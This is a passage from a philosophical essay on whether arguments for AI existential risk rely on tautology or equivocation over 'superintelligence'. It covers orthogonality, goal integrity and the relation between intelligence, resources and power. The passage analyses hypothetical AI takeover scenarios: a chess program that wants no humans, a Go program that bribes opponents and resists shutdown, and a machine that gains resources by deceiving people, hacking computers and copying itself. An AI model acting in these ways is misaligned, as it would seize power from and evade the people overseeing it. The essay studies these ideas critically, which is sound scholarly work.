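A defender may tell a critic of the average reading to use the strong definition instead, which guarantees that the victory premise is true. The forecaster who took a superintelligence's victory to be certain doubled her estimate of the risk in this way. To compare the two readings, suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that people will build a system that beats humans on average, and a 50% chance that such a system would prevail in a conflict with humanity. Leaving aside whether the system's goals conflict with ours, the chance that people will build one that would prevail is 0.4 × 0.5,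 or 20%.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them people build a machine that beats humans on average, and in 20 of those 40 the machine would win a conflict. Under the every-contest reading, only the machines in those 20 futures count as superintelligences. The chance that a superintelligence would prevail therefore rises from 50% to 100%, and the chance that people will build one falls from 40% to 20%. The chance that people will build a machine that would win a conflict is still 20%.

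The fallacy is to take the 40% from the average reading and the 100% from the every-contest reading:

| | Average reading | Every-contest reading | The two mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build a superintelligence | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| It would prevail | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The mistake is easy to make because both premises use the word "superintelligence" and each figure is correct under its own reading of it. Someone might get the 40% from how fast machines are improving at tests and professional tasks, and then get the 100% from the meaning of the word. The best way to avoid the mistake is to replace the word with its definition wherever it occurs. The premises are then that people may well build a system that outscores humans on average, and that a system that beats humans in every contest would win a conflict with them. The two probabilities clearly can't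 be multiplied, because they concern different systems.

The 20% under the every-contest reading is a maximum. Suppose that in 5 of the 20 futures the winning machine would still be worse than people at something harmless, such as comforting children. In those 5 futures it would not count as a superintelligence, so the figure would fall to 15%, although humanity would still lose a conflict in 20 futures out of 100. The strong definition can therefore also make the danger look smaller than it is. If we are worried about conflict, it would be better to define dangerous systems by how they would fare in a conflict and ignore other environments.

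### Picking out the systems that matter

Yudkowsky's idea of a "powerful optimization process" comes close to making AI risk true by definition, but it also suggests the best reply to the charge of tautology. He considers the idea necessary and sufficient for discussing AI with global effects, and in *Optimization* he adds that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future towards what it prefers could neither help nor harm us much. A defender can therefore admit that the term implies great effects by definition, and say that Yudkowsky chose it for that reason, because the machines that would win are the ones worth worrying about.

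Suppose astronomers define a "city-killer" as an asteroid that will hit the Earth and destroy a city. "A city-killer would destroy a city" is then true by definition, but the definition is still useful because astronomers can use it to search for such asteroids.

The reply makes a machine's relevance depend on how good it is at conflict, not on its average score or whether it is "really" intelligent. A machine that is very good at conflict is relevant even if it is poor at most games, and brilliance at games does not make a machine relevant if it is helpless in conflict.

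A faulty program that wrongly reported a missile attack could start a nuclear war without pursuing any goal, so software doesn't have to be a powerful optimization process to cause a global disaster. But the argument for AI risk concerns a machine that pursues its goals against ours, and Yudkowsky's filter seems about right for that.

The reply leaves open whether any such system will ever exist. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's size and orbit years before an impact and use well-tested physics to predict its path. To recognise a powerful optimization process before a conflict, we would similarly need properties that we could observe in a laboratory and good reasons to think a machine with those properties would win. The definition does not supply either.

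### Yudkowsky's warnings

In two essays from February 2008, Yudkowsky himself warned against using a definition for more than this. In *The Parable of Hemlock*, Socrates drinks the poison while two bystanders discuss whether it will kill him. One, a philosophy student, says it must, because all men are mortal by definition and Socrates is a man. When the poison doesn't kill him, the student concludes that Socrates can't have been a man.

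The defender who denies that a machine which lost to humanity was ever a superintelligence is making the student's second move, and Yudkowsky's comment on the student applies to both of them. If being mortal is part of what "human" means, you can't conclude that Socrates was human until you see him die, even if you observe that he speaks Greek and has red blood. Likewise, on the every-contest reading, we couldn't be sure that a machine was a superintelligence until it had beaten us, and guessing in advance would mean guessing whether it would win.

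Yudkowsky also explains why a valid argument from a definition is no evidence. Evidence for a claim is something we are more likely to see if the claim is true than if it is false. "All humans are mortal; Socrates is human; therefore Socrates is mortal" is valid in every possible world, including worlds where hemlock is harmless and worlds where Socrates never existed. "A superintelligence would win" is also true by definition in a world where no machine will ever match humanity, so it is no evidence that we don't live in that world. A reader commenting on MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun The Parable of Hemlock* compared this to painting "horse" on a pig and said the pig still won't win the Kentucky Derby.

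In the other essay, *Arguing "By Definition"*, Yudkowsky thinks that we ordinarily just say humans are vulnerable to hemlock, and are tempted to add "by definition" when somebody has raised a doubt. In his example, someone has seen Socrates in the fields with herbalists who were trying to prepare an antidote. Anyone who replies that humans are mortal by definition is ignoring this evidence and predicting Socrates's fate as if they knew only that he was human.

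A critic might point out that a particular AI would depend on a power supply its operators control. Replying that a superintelligence would by definition find a way round this ignores the critic's information. One could instead reply that clever opponents often find moves nobody foresaw, which is a prediction from experience and could turn out to be wrong about this machine.

Yudkowsky says he had informally tracked for thirteen years how often people use "by definition" correctly. He concluded that, outside mathematics, the phrase is among the most alarming signs of a flawed argument. He allows for exceptions and credits the physicist Richard Feynman with the first correct use he noticed.

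Yudkowsky recommends reasoning from resemblance. Socrates looks, talks and bleeds like the people hemlock has killed, so it will probably kill him too. But no machine has yet fought humanity as a whole, so we have no similar cases to compare a new one with. When resemblance isn't enough, as with the antidote, Yudkowsky says we have to discuss the details, such as how coniine, the poison in hemlock, paralyses the muscles until the victim can't breathe. An argument for the victory premise would need similar details about what the machine could do, how people could respond, and why their response would fail.

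## Two senses of intelligence in one argument

Taking one probability from the average reading of "superintelligence" and another from the every-contest reading is equivocation. An argument equivocates when a word changes meaning between premises, so that each premise is true in some sense of the word but no single sense makes them all true.

Suppose every member of a chess club has a doctorate in history. Someone argues that every member is a doctor, that doctors can prescribe antibiotics, and that every member can therefore prescribe antibiotics. The second claim is false if "doctor" means a person with a doctorate, and the first is false if it means a physician. A premise connecting the two meanings, such as "every member with a doctorate is also a physician", would save the argument, but we would have to ask the members whether it was true.

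Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk makes this mistake with the word "intelligence". Their objection concerns the machine's goals, not whether the machine would win a conflict. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite Müller and Cannon's paper as a rare example of rigorous academic work on the sceptical side.

### General and instrumental intelligence

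Müller and Cannon accept both premises in their reconstruction of the argument, provided that "intelligence" has a different sense in each. When Bostrom and others explain why a superintelligence would be out of human control, they describe something like human intelligence, but much more of it. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, which they take to include the ability to reflect on one's goals. When Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, he means instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon count the goal-achievement definition as instrumental too.

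One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so the argument can use both senses. One answer is that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the machine's instrumental abilities, while the machine that escapes our control also has other abilities.

The argument therefore has to use one sense throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both. If "intelligence" means general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a machine far more intelligent than us should be able to do the same. A defender could say that intelligent agents can't or wouldn't reflect on their goals, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

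Müller and Cannon doubt that a superintelligent machine would be a threat if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. The Go program AlphaGo is already superhuman at finding means to its end, and it endangers nobody, because it doesn't deal with anything outside the game. They discuss a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which a chess computer told to maximise its performance works out that it would do better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no humans. This computer is dangerous because it can look beyond the chessboard, an ability Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

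Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program, and list which thoughts it could have if the argument were right. It could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. But it apparently couldn't realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They call this division arbitrary.

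Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might repair the argument. The first is relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, which would leave the machine nothing to find out by reflecting. This would save the orthogonality thesis, but they object that people who warn of AI risk neither state nor justify it. The second is that the machine could see that its goals are bad without being moved to change them. They accept that this is possible but think it needs its own defence, and they say it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from AI, but add that they "could well be wrong somewhere" and that badly designed instrumental AI could still do great damage.

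### Three conceptions in Bostrom's book

One online critic of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* finds the same kind of fault in more of the argument. He says the book uses "intelligence" to mean three things: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can do, a single measurable quantity like the one IQ tests try to capture, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

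Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff, in which a machine rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, illustrates the shift. Like Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, it starts from a machine that is better than we are at designing machines. For exponential growth, Bostrom also needs a quantity that grows in proportion to its current size. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, there may be no such quantity. If it is a single quantity, a machine could have a lot of it, and score highly on every IQ test, without being good at designing AI.

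The critic rates how likely four outcomes are under each conception of intelligence. The "superpowers" are six abilities that Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation.

| | All human cognitive tasks | One quantity, like IQ | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
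| Absurd goals, such as maximising paperclips | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Bostrom needs all four outcomes, and no column makes all of them likely. The critic admits that the ratings are vague and subjective, and some are stronger than his reasons for them. He points out that planning skill isn't enough to use language or manipulate people. This shows that the superpowers don't follow from the planning conception, but it doesn't show that a good planner is highly unlikely to have them. A machine could satisfy all three descriptions at once.

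An argument may therefore use several conceptions of intelligence if it also gives a reason to think that the same machine would satisfy them all. If the machine's goal is absurd, the defender has to show that a machine able to write poetry and analyse moral dilemmas could still care only about paperclips. The critic finds this extraordinarily unlikely. One reader replied that people with a deep grasp of literature and a talent for moral philosophy have had desires that were terrible for everyone else. The argument for AI risk requires only that the machine's goals conflict with ours, not that they be as extreme as caring only about paperclips.

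### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

Häggström replies to Müller and Cannon that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals and thinks it might sometimes do so, but he calls it an open question how often.

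He denies that reflection would usually change them. An AI that wants paperclips, and wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead, needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Because it still wants paperclips, it will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its current goal will nearly always produce more. Writers on AI call this goal integrity. Müller and Cannon's general fits this account quite well, because he gives up a battle, which is only a means, to win the war, which is his end. The example would support their conclusion only if he asked whether the war was worth winning.

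Häggström allows exceptions. The paperclip AI would agree to change its goal if a more powerful AI offered it 10^17 paperclips to take up ecosystem preservation and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found if it refused. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, collects counterexamples that depend on the machine's environment. They refute only the strong orthogonality thesis, that in any given environment nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. The weak thesis is that for nearly any such pair there is some environment where they can go together. But the weak thesis is very little help in judging the risk, since an environment where a brilliant machine could keep a murderous goal might be nothing like ours.

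He answers the AlphaGo+++ list by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible", which are that an agent could consider a thought and that it would come to believe it. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. Whether it would come to believe this depends on whether it is true, since greater intelligence also makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and the killings don't affect the number of wins, the statement is false. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can recognize that the statement is true and still have no reason to care.

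Häggström identifies one way most of this could fail. There might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and, having learned them, would be compelled to act on. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but won't rule it out, and he notes that an objective morality might require human extinction.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't discover a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been paperclip maximisation, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". On this reasoning, any goal the machine abandons was never its final goal, so no example could show a final goal changing. Häggström admits that the answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a machine can have a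 stable final goal, which the moral truths he describes would make impossible.

### Later replies

When Müller and Cannon discussed their paper online, several readers similarly argued that an agent can consider any moral proposition without being moved by it. One added that even a machine whose goals wouldn't survive reflection might be too busy to reflect until 30,000,000 years after it had destroyed all life. Müller and Cannon granted that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, but maintained that a machine general enough to threaten humanity's existence would be too general for the orthogonality thesis to hold. They also conceded that the argument might not need the claim that a superintelligence would definitely be out of control.

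Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) supports Häggström's main point that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give a machine a motive to change it. Dung answers the objection that humans do revise their final goals by suggesting that these goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. He also answers the argument from moral truths. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some motive to avoid it. Dung points out that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, these philosophers will conclude that its judgement wasn't sincere, but their definition wouldn't prevent the killing.

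Dung also offers evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to collect as much as possible of a reward they specify. They can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have gone round in circles indefinitely because this earned points. Skill and goal seem to vary independently in these cases, but Dung leaves open whether the same is true of the broad skills that a superintelligence would need. If developers could teach those skills only by rewarding certain goals, we could infer something about a machine's goals from its abilities.

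I think these replies answer most of the charge of equivocation. We can take "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve one's goals across a wide range of situations, including those that involve people. This skill is broad enough to worry about and doesn't by itself give a machine good goals. Müller and Cannon have shown that it may come with an understanding of ethics, but their argument requires that it also come with a motive to act on that understanding.

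Using one sense of intelligence throughout still doesn't complete the argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses a version that treats intelligence as skill at means-ends reasoning and keeps the orthogonality thesis as a separate premise. This version also needs the claim that agents with very different final goals would all seek power as a means to those goals. The paper reports that nobody has yet formalised this claim in a satisfactory and general way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of this claim don't establish a version strong enough for the risk argument. These disputes concern the conflict premise, and changing the definition of intelligence won't settle them.

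### Whether the tautology returns

Häggström relies only on instrumental intelligence, which invites the objection that the victory premise is now a tautology. He explains the paperclip machine's success by what such intelligence is good at by definition.

He doesn't answer this objection in his paper. He explains in detail why the machine would keep its goal and why understanding ethics wouldn't stop it, but he gives no comparable account of why people would fail to stop it. The only circularity he admits concerns stable goals. The omission is understandable because he was replying to Müller and Cannon, who didn't accuse him of a tautology and who granted that a superintelligence, in at least one sense of the word, would be out of control.

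He could answer it by defining instrumental intelligence as skill at finding means, as Bostrom does, rather than success in reaching ends. A grandmaster who takes over a lost position may find the best move every time and still lose. A machine that far exceeds us in this sense could likewise find better plans than ours and still be defeated, so the victory premise could be false and needs evidence. But Dung describes intelligence as the ability to attain arbitrary goals, which raises the same problem again.

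A definition can also make AI seem safe without evidence. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes a podcast debate in which Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we really meant by an incomplete instruction. She said it would be an error to call a machine superhumanly intelligent if it used up all the energy in the universe to do some simple task. Russell used "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to influence the future in the service of many different goals. In Mitchell's sense, it may be true by definition that no superintelligence would make this mistake, but a machine that is intelligent only in Russell's sense could still make it. The post suggests that they should have debated whether machines of that kind are dangerous.

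### Equivocation or tautology

The same step in the argument can't be both a tautology and an equivocation. Consider the step from "people will build a superintelligence" to "it would win a conflict with humanity". If "superintelligence" means a machine that would win, and keeps that meaning throughout, the step is valid but trivial, and there is no equivocation. If the first claim instead uses the word for a machine with broad abilities, the step isn't a tautology, because whether such a machine would win is an open question. A defender who then says that it would win by definition has equivocated by changing the meaning of the word.

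The sentence "a superintelligence would win" is still a tautology if we read it on its own and in the strong sense, but it is then about a different set of machines from those in the forecast. A critic who can't tell which sense a writer intends may reasonably say that the argument has one of the two faults.

Someone could make the machine's victory true by definition in one step and equivocate in another about whether the machine would reflect on its goals. Müller and Cannon think the argument goes wrong through this equivocation.

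If the charge of equivocation is correct, it is more serious than the charge of tautology, because equivocation leaves the conclusion unsupported. A tautology is true, so an argument that contains one can still be sound if someone establishes the other premises. But Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation has a good answer, unless a machine with moral insight would have to act on it. The charge of tautology is stronger against Häggström's repaired version of the argument, because he relies on the definition where he needs a reason to expect that humans would lose.

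The repaired argument could work without that definition. Dung remarks in a footnote that an AI superior in some strategically important domains might plausibly overpower humanity even if it were not a superintelligence. This claim could be false, and we can investigate it by asking which domains matter and how large an advantage a machine would need in them.

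## Intelligence, resources and power

How large an advantage in intelligence a machine would need also depends on each side's resources, meaning whatever it can draw on besides its own thinking, such as money, time, computing, allies and legal authority. A brilliant general with a hundred soldiers will probably lose to a mediocre one with an army. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, whatever the source of that ability. If we score agents only by what they achieve, we measure their power and may mistake it for intelligence.

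When Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization in bits, the economist Robin Hanson commented under *Measuring Optimization Power* that it was "not yet clear what distinguishes this from wealth and power", because these also let people reach goals that were unlikely at the outset. Suppose a billionaire wants an opera house in a desert. Very few of the possible arrangements of the sand and stone include one, so he scores a very large number of bits when it is built, even though he only paid for it.

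Another commenter thought wealth was just a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone pays clever engineers to design it. This explains where much of the billionaire's success comes from, but it supports Hanson's point, because the architects did the thinking and the man who paid them is credited with the bits. A later commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, by steps that would never occur to Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

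### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain, and that his next post would explain the difference. That post, "Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization" (28 October 2008), uses the division by resources described earlier. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, one can also divide by the amount of optimization that went into making the system. Dividing by resources makes the billionaire look less impressive, because his opera house cost a fortune. It does the same to the village idiot if he has to empty the account to get what Einstein could have got by writing a letter.

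This answer separates intelligence from wealth. Yudkowsky accepts in the same post that when two equally intelligent agents compete with different resources, the one with more will usually win. He adds that anyone interested in sheer impact can speak of optimization power instead. But he thinks a mind with a broad range can make up for a great deal. If the rules had allowed it, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, could have won by kicking the computer off the table. He could have done that only because he was in the room and could use his legs. A machine with much better ideas than ours but no means of carrying them out would be at the same disadvantage as Deep Blue.

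Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense. He suggested a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on all its inputs and features. A bakery's output, for example, depends on its ovens, its flour and the skill of its bakers. Once we know the function, we can work out how much the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. If that input is cognitive ability, the result is the returns to intelligence. Hanson saw that the hard part would be deciding which of a system's features count as its intelligence.

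In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky objected that this also divides one quantity by another, the extra output by the extra input. But he conceded that his own division was "handwaving". He imagined two minds working on the same problem, one getting 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and the other getting 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion steps, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. An 80-bit outcome is about a trillion times harder to reach by chance than a 40-bit one, and the second mind found it with only twice the computation.

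Yudkowsky was willing to accept an ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This leaves some pairs unranked. If one program plays better chess with a second per move and another plays better with an hour per move, neither is simply more intelligent. We also cannot use the ordering to predict who would win a conflict between a machine in a data centre and several billion people with armies, because the two sides would not have the same resources.

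### What counts as a resource

To compare agents with the same resources, we need to know what to count. Money and computing steps come in interchangeable units, but Yudkowsky points out that knowledge doesn't. If he draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, no memory can replace another, and it is unclear how much he has used. Market prices would express everything in one unit, but he objects that somebody has to set them, and that a society with stupid hedge funds will end up with stupid valuations. We also couldn't use an economy's own prices to measure how smart that economy is.

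Firms raise the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer joins a chip manufacturer and designs a better chip within a year, using tools and procedures that her colleagues have refined for forty years. If we count all of that as resources she used, her achievement per unit of resource is tiny, but so is everyone else's, because any engineer today draws on several centuries of science. If we count none of it, she seems far more intelligent than an equally gifted engineer of 1960. We could treat the whole firm as the agent, so that its accumulated knowledge becomes part of its ability. But the firm may have bought some of that knowledge by hiring people away from its competitors, which raises the same problem as the billionaire and his architects.

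A commenter under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed that something is a resource if it can serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. By this test, an hour and a dollar are resources, but a password and most knowledge are not, because using them for one goal leaves them available for others.

The test is easy to apply, but it misses much of what makes people powerful. A head of government who signs one order can sign another tomorrow. She may lose some goodwill each time, but she keeps her legal authority, which is the main reason anyone carries out the orders. An efficiency measure based on this test would omit most of that authority and attribute the results to her intelligence.

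### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

Patel's essay of 16 May 2026 centres on authority. When someone asked him what intelligence was, he defined it as the ability to achieve goals. They asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point and added that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He grants that such people are clever and competent, but says we don't think of a superintelligence as Trump "but more so".

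One could instead define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts. Patel observes that, under this definition, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, since physicists are not running the world. He suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. In his view, we draw the wrong lesson from games like Go and Diplomacy because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority.

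Patel thinks people who worry about AI conflate power-seeking machines with machines that are superintelligent in science and technology. He doesn't deny that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives. But developers are making their systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power.

Patel finds a closer connection between intelligence and power in groups than in individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but many inventors like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal capitalist way, rather than a single AI to outthink everybody.

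The Stalin example works against anyone who judges intelligence by what a person has achieved. It works less well against Legg and Hutter, because Stalin achieved his goals while controlling the party, the police and the army. To apply their definition, we would have to test him in many other environments, including ones where nobody obeyed him. Their formula treats the agent only as a rule for choosing actions, so an army or a fortune belongs to the environment. Stalin the dictator and Stalin the Siberian exile would have the same score if they followed the same rule, and that score might be quite ordinary.

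This protects the definition from Patel's objection but brings back the average reading, so we still can't infer from a high score how a machine would do in an environment where humans start with nearly all the resources.

### Replies to Patel

Lucas Klein, who commented on the essay, asked whether Trump would achieve his goals more effectively with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Klein argues that if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, this means only that other traits also matter, such as charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk. He is right about the logic. The tallest player in a basketball league is rarely its top scorer, because scoring also depends on speed, aim and training, but height still helps.

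Klein accepts Patel's emphasis on groups but doesn't find it reassuring. He says humans on the savannah are powerful only in large enough groups, but a single AI is already a group because it can copy itself and transfer its memories. He adds that AIs can communicate with one another far more easily than with humans.

In a reply to the copy of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer takes this further. The writer argues that humans have to combine the abilities of different people, which gives power to whoever is best placed to direct them, while thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could pursue the same goals without that arrangement. An AI with the right training could also, in principle, combine a great physicist's understanding of nature with a politician's understanding of people, so the writer thinks we could learn little about it from Trevithick's fate.

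If power depends on getting many people to work with you, copies of a machine could replace some of those people. This seems to me the best reply to Patel, but it relies on a resource, because, as the same writer notes, the number of copies depends on how much computing there is to run them. Computing takes chips and electricity, which mostly belong to companies that can switch them off. So the power a machine gains by copying itself depends on how much computing it can get and keep.

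### IQ, income and national wealth

Patel cites the economist Garett Jones to support his contrast between individuals and groups. He reports that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does.

The claim about individuals holds up. *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (Strenze, 2007) pooled studies that followed people over time and found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and later income. Someone 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) above average would therefore earn, on average, only a fifth of a standard deviation more than the mean, and differences in intelligence would account for about 4% of the variation in income. The correlations with education and occupation were higher, at roughly 0.5 and 0.4, so income may understate how much intelligence helps people succeed.

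These figures cover only differences among humans, a limit of such data that Yudkowsky had already pointed out in 2008 by asking how much you would pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund. A correlation depends on how widely the people in the sample differ. If each extra point of ability had the same effect on income as it does now, but people's abilities varied ten times as much, the correlation would rise from 0.2 to about 0.9. A modest correlation among humans is therefore compatible with an enormous advantage for a mind far outside the human range, but also with a small one, because the effect of each extra point might shrink to nothing at higher levels of ability.

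The claim about nations is much less secure. Many comparisons rely on figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen compiled, partly from small or unrepresentative samples. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average more than ten points higher than Lynn and Vanhanen's. Even with perfect data, the correlation would be hard to interpret, because richer countries can afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Patel doesn't really need these figures, because cases like Trevithick's can support his point that a society benefits from inventors who get little for themselves.

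### Separating intelligence from power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we would reason more clearly if we split the idea of intelligence into capability and power. Capability is roughly what a system can do, and power is its ability to change its environment. They observe that modern people can alter the planet's climate, which our distant ancestors couldn't, although the two groups are biologically very similar. The difference in power comes from knowledge and tools.

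Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, though they predict limits on how far AI will outdo trained people at certain tasks. As they describe it, people who worry about superintelligence fear that growing capability will give AI systems more and more power, and that humans will then lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor want to focus on preventing capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They think writers who fear superintelligence are too pessimistic about the chances of doing so, and therefore rely on giving the machine the right goals.

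Klein's reply to Patel is a difficulty for them too. If a capable AI can copy itself, its capability may bring it power before anyone decides to grant it any. People also have reasons to hand over power. A company that finds an AI system good at writing code may well let it install the code without review to save time.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this, because their view requires only that people can limit how much capability turns into power. Deepika Yadav, another of Patel's commenters, thinks his distinction is useful but limited, since power often depends on abilities beyond technical ones. But she also says that the danger comes when high intelligence is connected to agency, access and resources, which implies that high intelligence could exist without them.

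John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made a similar distinction while still defining intelligence in terms of goals. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". On this definition, strength, money and public office also help people achieve goals, but a person can have plenty of them without being intelligent.

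A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a vastly intelligent AI with sensors and a power supply but no internet connection, robot arm or contact with people. McCarthy's definition sensibly allows this AI to have any level of intelligence and still achieve nothing. If we judged it by results alone, it wouldn't be intelligent at all, because it wouldn't steer the future. To find out how intelligent it was, we would have to give it at least a screen and a few problems to solve.

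The definition is harder to apply to an AI's hardware. A person can't buy a second brain, but an operator can double the number of chips an AI runs on. If the extra chips make the AI more intelligent, money can buy intelligence, and the definition no longer excludes one of the resources we wanted it to exclude. If they don't, somebody has to decide how many chips count as the AI's own.

### A prime minister in and out of office

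Suppose a prime minister loses an election on Thursday and leaves office on Friday, but wants the same things and thinks equally well on both days. We can score her in three ways.

If we count everything an officeholder can achieve, from whatever source, as part of her intelligence, her intelligence drops sharply when she leaves office. While she is in office, a very high score guarantees that she gets her way, because that is what the score measures.

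If we measure intelligence as achievement per unit of resource, the result depends on what we count as a resource. Suppose, with invented figures, that a politician steers events by 12 bits in office using 3 units of money and staff, and by 3 bits using 1 unit after losing an election. Her score falls from 4 bits per unit to 3, so by this measure losing the election made her slightly less intelligent. But if we count her legal authority in office as another 3 units, her score in office was only 2, and losing the election made her more intelligent.

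If we measure only her cognitive skill, as McCarthy's definition suggests, nothing changes on Friday.

| What we measure | In office | Out of office | Does a high score imply that she gets her way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goal achievement | High | Low | Yes, by definition |
| Achievement per resource | 4, or 2 if authority counts | 3 | No, because she may have few resources |
| Cognitive skill alone | The same | The same | No, because skill may not make up for lost office |

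### The choice for the victory premise

The claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity means different things depending on whether its resources count as part of its intelligence. If they do, the claim is true by definition, as it is when superintelligence is defined as the ability to win every contest. The uncertainty then moves to the premise that superintelligence will arrive, because that premise now also predicts that the machine will end up with enough money, computing power and influence to defeat everyone else.

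If intelligence doesn't include resources, tests of reasoning or programming are relevant evidence for the arrival premise, but the victory premise needs separate evidence. We would have to know how far cognitive ability can make up for a lack of resources, which is a question about the returns to intelligence.

A toy production function shows how the outcome of a conflict could depend on how much cognitive ability adds to strength. Suppose each side's strength equals its cognitive ability raised to some power *a*, multiplied by its resources, and a machine has ten times humanity's ability but a thousandth of its resources. If *a* is 2, the machine's strength is 100 × 1/1,000, or a tenth of humanity's, and it loses. If *a* is 3, the two sides are equal. If *a* is 4, the machine's strength is 10,000 × 1/1,000, or ten times humanity's, and it wins. Real conflicts don't follow such a simple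 formula, and nobody has a scale on which "ten times the ability" has a clear meaning. But any formula of this kind needs a parameter like *a*, and we can't derive its value from a definition of intelligence.

A defender can reply that a very intelligent machine wouldn't stay short of resources. It could earn money, persuade people to help it, break into other computers to run copies of itself, and use each gain to make the next. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, and it isn't true by definition, because the process might fail. The machine would have to gain resources faster than people noticed and responded. Some resources, such as a bank's approval or the command of troops, depend on people who can refuse, so the machine would have to deceive those people, win them over or manage without them.

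## What it means to predict success from ability

To predict that a machine would gain resources faster than people could stop it, we would have to start from some judgement of its ability. That judgement can tell us something about the future even if "able agents succeed" is true by definition, because we often judge ability by past results and then predict future results from it. Patients choose a surgeon because her earlier operations went well. Even if a good record is all they mean by "skilled", their confidence in her is a substantive claim, because the next operation could still go badly.

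This is the strongest reply to the charge, and much of it comes from older arguments about opium and evolution.

### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a medical candidate why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors applaud. Philosophers use the phrase for explanations that only restate what they are supposed to explain.

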